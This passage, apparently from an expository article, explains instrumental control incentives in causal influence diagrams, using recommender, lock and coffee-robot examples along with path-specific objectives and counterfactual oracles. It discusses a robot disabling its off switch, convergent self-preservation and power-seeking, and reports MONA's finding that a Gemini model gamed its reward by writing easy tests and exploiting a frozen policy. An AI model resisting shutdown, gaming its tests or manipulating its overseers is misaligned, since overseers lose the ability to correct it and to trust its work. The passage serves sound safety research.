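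Everitt and colleagues call the instrumental control incentive a refinement of value of control. That is accurate for graphs, since a graph that admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ also admits positive value of control for $X$. Any path from the decision through $X$ to utility contains a path from $X$ to utility, and this part remains in the minimal reduction. In a particular model, though, a variable can have the incentive without positive value of control, because value of control measures the value of *extra* control, and an agent may already have all the control it can use.

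This case also shows that the incentive need not explain the decision. The recommender would choose the political post even if opinions never changed, because it would still earn 0.4 rather than 0.3. Definitions of intention are meant to capture this difference between having an incentive and acting because of it.

With $a = -0.2$ and $b = 0.4$, the changed opinion reduces the recommender's clicks by 0.2. The recommender shows the political post because of its direct appeal, and would do better if the user's opinion stayed the same. The opinion still has an instrumental control incentive because the definition requires only that the two sides differ. In the introduction to his thesis, Carey says the incentive is present when an agent can influence a variable "and thereby increase the expected utility". This description excludes the third recommender, but the thesis's formal definition includes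 it.

The definition would match that description if it required $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ to be lower than $\mathcal{U}$ on average, rather than just different. The graphical criterion would stay the same, because its soundness proof shows that the two utilities are equal when there is no path, and in the completeness model utility falls from 1 to 0. A graph therefore can't show whether an agent's influence on a variable helps or harms its score.

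Ties between policies raise a further problem. If $a = 0.2$ and $b = -0.2$, both posts earn 0.3 clicks and every policy is optimal. $U_{O_0}$ is 0.1 for a recommender that always shows political posts, and $U_{O_1}$ is 0.5 for one that always shows apolitical posts. Both differ from 0.3, so under the 2020 definition the opinion has an instrumental control incentive, even though the recommender has no reason to prefer either post. If the same $d$ had to change the expected clicks under every optimal policy, there would be no incentive, since neither value of $d$ changes them under the policy that always chooses it.

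### Several decisions

If we treat an agent's whole strategy as a single decision, we can't tell which of its separate decisions an incentive belongs to. We can instead examine one decision at a time, with fixed rules for the others, but then the answer can depend on those rules.

Carey gives the example of a two-digit lock that opens only on 9, 9. The agent chooses the first digit, then the second, and earns 1 if the lock opens. If its rule for the first digit is to choose 9, the second digit determines whether the lock opens, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on that digit at the second decision. If its rule is to choose 8, the lock stays closed whatever the second digit is, so the agent has no such incentive.

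Carey therefore distinguishes four versions of an incentive at a given decision, each of which implies the next. The incentive may be present:

1. under all policies;
2. under all optimal policies;
3. under at least one optimal policy;
4. under at least one policy of any kind.

In the lock example, every optimal policy starts with 9, so the incentive on the second digit exists under every optimal policy but not under every policy.

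The single-decision criterion can still rule out all four versions if we treat every decision except the one under study as an ordinary variable. If the resulting graph has no directed path from the decision through $X$ to utility, no choice of rules for the other decisions can produce an instrumental control incentive on $X$. This is because the soundness proof covers every function those ordinary variables could have, including any such rules. If there is a path, the graph allows the incentive under some policy, though not necessarily a good one.

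For example, if the agent can't see its first digit when it chooses the second, no path leads from the first decision to the second digit, so the first decision can't have an instrumental control incentive on that digit. If the agent sees the first digit, an arrow runs from the first decision to the second, and the graph admits the incentive.

*MONA* (2025) applies the criterion to each action in multi-step reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action can affect every later state and reward, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on all of them. *MONA* proposes scoring each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. No path then runs from the action through later states to its score, which rules out an incentive on those states. The theorem states that the ordinary agent *has* the incentives, but the criterion shows only that the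 graph admits them.

These guarantees assume that the rest of the system doesn't adapt to the agent. Everitt and colleagues point to a common reinforcement learning design in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and no directed path runs from the action through the state of the environment to that score, so by the single-decision criterion the actor has no instrumental control incentive on the state. But the critic learns to predict the actual reward, which does depend on the state. It therefore comes to give higher scores to actions that change the state in ways that increase reward, and the actor behaves as if it had the incentive.

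## How control incentives relate to instrumental goals and safer objectives

An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues as a means to another end. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to develop the same few instrumental goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, almost whatever their final goals were. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed this idea under the name instrumental convergence. It remains a central worry, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes self-preservation and power-seeking as near-universal consequences of goal-directed optimisation.

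Carey suggests viewing such drives as undesired instrumental control incentives. The definition makes the phrase "as a means" precise by excluding side effects that don't matter to the agent and facts the agent can't change. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. To succeed, it must get beans, operate the espresso machine and prevent anyone from switching the robot off first. Each step lies on a directed path from the robot's decision to its utility, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on each. It also admits one on the coffee itself, so the concept covers ends as well as means.

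An instrumental control incentive is a property of one model, with one objective and one environment, while the convergence thesis is a much broader claim about most objectives in many environments. For almost any objective, one can draw a path from a robot's decision through "still switched on" to its utility, but this shows only that each objective *could* produce the incentive.

An instrumental control incentive also doesn't show which outcome the agent prefers. Suppose a robot will be switched off unless it disables its off switch, and it gets utility *v* if it stays on and 0 if it is switched off. If *v* = 1, it disables the switch, and it would lose 1 if it were off. If *v* = −1, it leaves the switch alone, and it would lose 1 if it were on. The robot has an instrumental control incentive on being switched on in both cases, but it resists shutdown only in the first. To argue for convergence,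 one would have to specify which objectives are likely and show that most of them favour the same outcome.

### Influence as the reason for a decision

Ward and colleagues define intention to capture why an agent chose its action. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't water them. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would still have a reason to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

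For a single variable $X$, an agent that follows policy $\pi$ rather than an alternative $\hat{\pi}$ intends to influence $X$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[\mathcal{U}_{X_{\pi}}]$$

The right-hand side is the expected utility the alternative would have if $X$ still behaved as it does under $\pi$. The full definition also covers sets of variables and requires that no smaller set satisfies the condition.

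We can apply this to the three simplified recommenders. Their expected clicks are $U = 0.3 + aO + bD$, where $D = 1$ for a political post and $O = 1$ for the opinion it produces. If $O$ were 1 whichever post was shown, an apolitical post would get $0.3 + a$ expected clicks.

- With $a = 0.4$ and $b = -0.1$, that is 0.7, more than the 0.6 from a political post. The recommender intends to influence opinion.
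- With $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.1$, it is 0.7 against 0.8, so there is no such intention.
- With $a = -0.2$ and $b = 0.4$, it is 0.1 against 0.5, so again there is none.

In all three cases, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on opinion. Carey's "subtractive" version of intention helps distinguish the cases by testing whether the agent's policy would do as badly as the alternative if it lost its influence on $X$. Without the changed opinion, a political post earns 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 respectively, and only 0.2 is below the 0.3 from an apolitical post.

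The result for $b = 0.1$ depends on how much detail the diagram includes. An agent can have several reasons that are each insufficient, like a donor who gives to charity to help people, impress friends and save tax, but wouldn't give for any one of these alone. Suppose we add a node for the political post's direct appeal. An apolitical post would then earn 0.7 with only the opinion guaranteed, 0.4 with only the appeal guaranteed, and 0.8 with both. Only guaranteeing both is enough to match the political post, so the recommender now intends to influence both.

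Intention and instrumental control incentives have the same graphical criterion, so a graph alone cannot distinguish them. Ward and colleagues proved this for their definition of intention, which builds on one that Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner published in 2018. Under the older definition, an agent could count as intending outcomes it cannot influence. For example, a recommender that earns the most when users fall asleep with the app running would count as intending their viewing only when they fall asleep.

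Intention depends on what the agent believes, which is hard to inspect in a trained system. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural test, which guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. The test agrees with their main definition of intention if the agent is optimal under every intervention and departs from the alternative policy only for a strict gain. In the video game CoinRun, other researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put a coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so it was not going there only to get the coin.

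The 2024 paper also applies the test to GPT-4, using single conversations as demonstrations. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin. By the behavioural test, this change means the model had intended to make the user seek help. In another conversation, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped trying once the user said the word, but not when the user said "apple".

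A third case was ambiguous. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and claimed to already know how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But naming the explosive may have led the model to recognise the text or give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case the intervention changed more than the outcome it was supposed to guarantee.

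### Influence as a side effect

Designers may also care about effects the agent has no use for. Carey defines an impact incentive by comparing optimal policies with a baseline policy $\pi'$. There is an impact incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some setting of the unmodelled causes gives

$$\delta(X^{\pi^*}, X^{\pi'}) > c$$

where $\delta$ measures distance and $c$ is a chosen threshold. If the baseline is to show only apolitical posts, all three recommenders have an impact incentive on opinion. If the baseline is to show only political posts, none of them does.

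A graph with one decision admits an impact incentive on $X$ exactly when both $X$ and some utility node are downstream of the decision, even if they are on separate paths. Both conditions are necessary because no policy can affect $X$ if it is not downstream, and every policy, including the baseline, is optimal if no utility node is downstream. Carey shows that the conditions are sufficient by constructing a model in which the decision, 0 or 1, is copied to both $X$ and utility. The optimal policy then sets $X$ to 1, while a baseline of always choosing 0 leaves it at 0.

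If posts affect both opinions and clicks, but opinions don't affect clicks, the graph rules out an instrumental control incentive on opinions. A recommender that maximises clicks may still change opinions a great deal.

### Scoring clicks at the original opinion

Carey proposes removing the recommender's instrumental control incentive by replacing actual clicks in its objective with the clicks the user would have given if their opinions had developed as they would after inert posts. In the simplified model, this means holding $O$ at 0 when scoring a post. The score becomes $0.3 + bD$, and no path runs from the post through the user's actual opinion to the score.

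| | $a = 0.4$, $b = -0.1$ | $a = 0.4$, $b = 0.1$ | $a = -0.2$, $b = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New score of a political post | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| New score of an apolitical post | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Post shown | apolitical | political | political |
| User's opinion | unchanged | changed | changed |
| Actual clicks | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Only the recommender that intended to change opinions switches to the apolitical post, and its clicks fall from 0.6 to 0.3. The other two still show political posts for their direct appeal and change opinions as a side effect.

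In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise this method. They call part of an environment, such as political beliefs, *delicate* if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. A path-specific objective scores an action $a$ by the utility it would produce if the delicate state $Z$ were as it would have been under a default action $\bar{a}$, written $\mathcal{U}_{a, Z_{\bar{a}}}$. To estimate that default state, designers can simulate a policy they trust, write a rule for how the state normally changes, or freeze it at its current value. The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, or the incentive to control that state returns.

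In a small test environment, an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching an ice cream by a long path and 10 for reaching it by a short path. A person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. The ordinary optimal agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent trained with the person's position held fixed in its objective takes the long path and earns 1, but if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. Its objective lets it respond to the person's position but doesn't reward it for changing that position.

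The second experiment used an existing simulation of news recommenders with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users gradually became more interested in whatever they saw, and good recommendations made them visit more often. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, since winning users over with good service seemed acceptable. Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating the default state slowed but did not stop the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Even random recommendations changed preferences, and accurate ones did so faster because they showed users the same topics repeatedly.

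A path-specific objective is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that influence the system has no incentive to exert is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues point out that several earlier proposals relied on this assumption without stating it, including methods for preventing reward tampering, in which a system alters its own reward function. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists reward tampering, political polarisation, deception and manipulation among the safety problems that researchers have modelled with SCIMs and related models.

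Hypothetical clicks are also difficult to estimate. Over several time steps, which users return affects later clicks both directly and by changing what users see and come to prefer. The objective counts the direct effect but excludes the effect through preferences, so the same variable must take its actual value along one path and its default value along another. No experiment can produce both in the same case, so designers need further assumptions or a simulator. Carey cites 2022 work by Micah Carroll and colleagues that uses one such set of assumptions to infer users' hidden preferences from gradual changes in their behaviour.

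### Predictions that nobody reads

Counterfactual oracles apply a similar idea to question-answering systems. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke proposed them in 2017 to prevent self-fulfilling predictions. The system sometimes gives an answer that nobody reads, and it earns a reward only for those answers.

In the earlier bankruptcy example, suppose the company has a 20% chance of failing, which rises to 90% if a trusted system publicly predicts failure. A system scored on all its published answers would predict failure, since it would be right 90% of the time rather than 80%. A counterfactual oracle is scored only on answers nobody reads. A prediction of failure would then be right only 20% of the time, so the oracle predicts survival. Everitt and colleagues list this design among the methods that remove instrumental control incentives. The design removes the path from the answer through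 the state of the world to the reward, but answers that people read can still affect the company.

Inspired by a related proposal for disconnecting an oracle from the effects of its answers, Bengio and colleagues propose a "disinterested" predictor, trained on a fixed dataset so that the consequences of releasing its predictions never affect its training. Older proposals tried to contain a system that might already have goals of its own, while this one aims to make such goals unlikely to develop. Bengio and colleagues prove that dangerous predictors are improbable under assumptions about the training process and how rare such predictors are to begin with. Their guarantee does not cover honest mistakes or misuse.

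### Penalising change

An impact penalty addresses side effects directly by subtracting $\lambda\,\delta(X, X')$ from the agent's score, where $X'$ is the baseline value of the protected variable and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the recommender with $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.1$, a political post would score $0.8 - \lambda$ because it moves opinion one unit from the baseline. Any $\lambda$ above 0.5 makes the apolitical post better, whereas scoring clicks at the original opinion left this recommender showing political posts.

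But the penalty depends on opinion, so it creates a new path from the decision through opinion to utility. As Carey notes, the agent now has an instrumental control incentive to keep opinion close to the baseline. With $\lambda = 0.6$, for example, the recommender shows an apolitical post and scores 0.3. If opinion changed anyway, its score would be 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.1. A more capable recommender might therefore work against changes of opinion that users make for their own reasons.

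Carey recommends a path-specific objective when the concern is manipulation and natural change is welcome. A penalty is more suitable if designers know how a variable ought to behave and want the system to defend it, as when a recommender should suppress posts by people trying to radicalise its users. A penalty can also be easier to estimate, because experiments can supply the data if it compares the distribution of opinions under the two policies rather than each user's opinion under both.

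### Two diagrams of one system

Carey credits Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, with an example that challenges the whole approach. A Q-learner is a reinforcement learning system that learns a score for each action in each situation, equal to the reward it expects to follow, and then takes the action with the highest score. Suppose its action affects the next state of the environment, which determines the reward. There are two ways to draw this:

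- If the whole learner is the agent and the reward is its utility, a path runs from the action through the next state to utility. The graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the next state.
- If the agent is only the part that picks the highest score, its utility is that score, which depends on the current state and the action. No path runs through the next state, so the graph rules out the incentive and admits only an impact incentive.

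Both diagrams describe the same physical system. A Q-learner trained on clicks with $a = 0.4$ and $b = -0.1$ would learn a score of 0.6 for political posts and 0.3 for apolitical ones. In the second diagram, changing users' opinions is a mere side effect, even though political posts score higher only because they change opinions. Carey accepts that harmful influence on the next state could still be "finely-tuned to the agent's objective".

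He replies that more fundamental modelling assumptions might determine which variables count as decisions. One candidate is the assumption that the mechanisms producing different variables are independent. He concedes that the answer would still depend on which parts of the system we treat as mechanisms and which as ordinary variables, and leaves this for further research. Adding the learned scores to the diagram as a second agent's decision does not help either, because the same variables then satisfy the criterion.

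The missing path in the second diagram is no more reassuring than it was for the actor and critic, because training adapts the learned scores to how opinions respond to posts. If opinions stopped responding, further training would lower a political post's score from 0.6 to 0.2.

*MONA* (2025) shows why the origin of a score matters. It tested an approval-based training method on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that had to write tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With the new method, it earned less measured reward but wrote better code. In another environment, the researchers calculated approval by letting a frozen policy finish the task and observing the result. The model learned to exploit the frozen policy, and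 multi-step cheating returned. Approval has to reflect whether a plan looks good to the overseer in advance, which leaves the agent with an incentive to manipulate the overseer's judgement.

Even with the right diagram, training may not produce an agent that pursues the objective in it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to study how to train a system to report its beliefs honestly, but one of its results applies more widely. If two objectives favour the same policies in every training condition but very different ones elsewhere, a training method that could produce any capable agent may produce one that pursues the wrong objective after deployment. For example, if users' opinions never changed during training, actual clicks and clicks at the original opinion would be identical. A recommender trained on the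 safer objective could still learn to pursue actual clicks, and so have an incentive to change opinions once it was able to. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes the related point that incentives of any kind affect behaviour only if they enter the agent's own decision problem.
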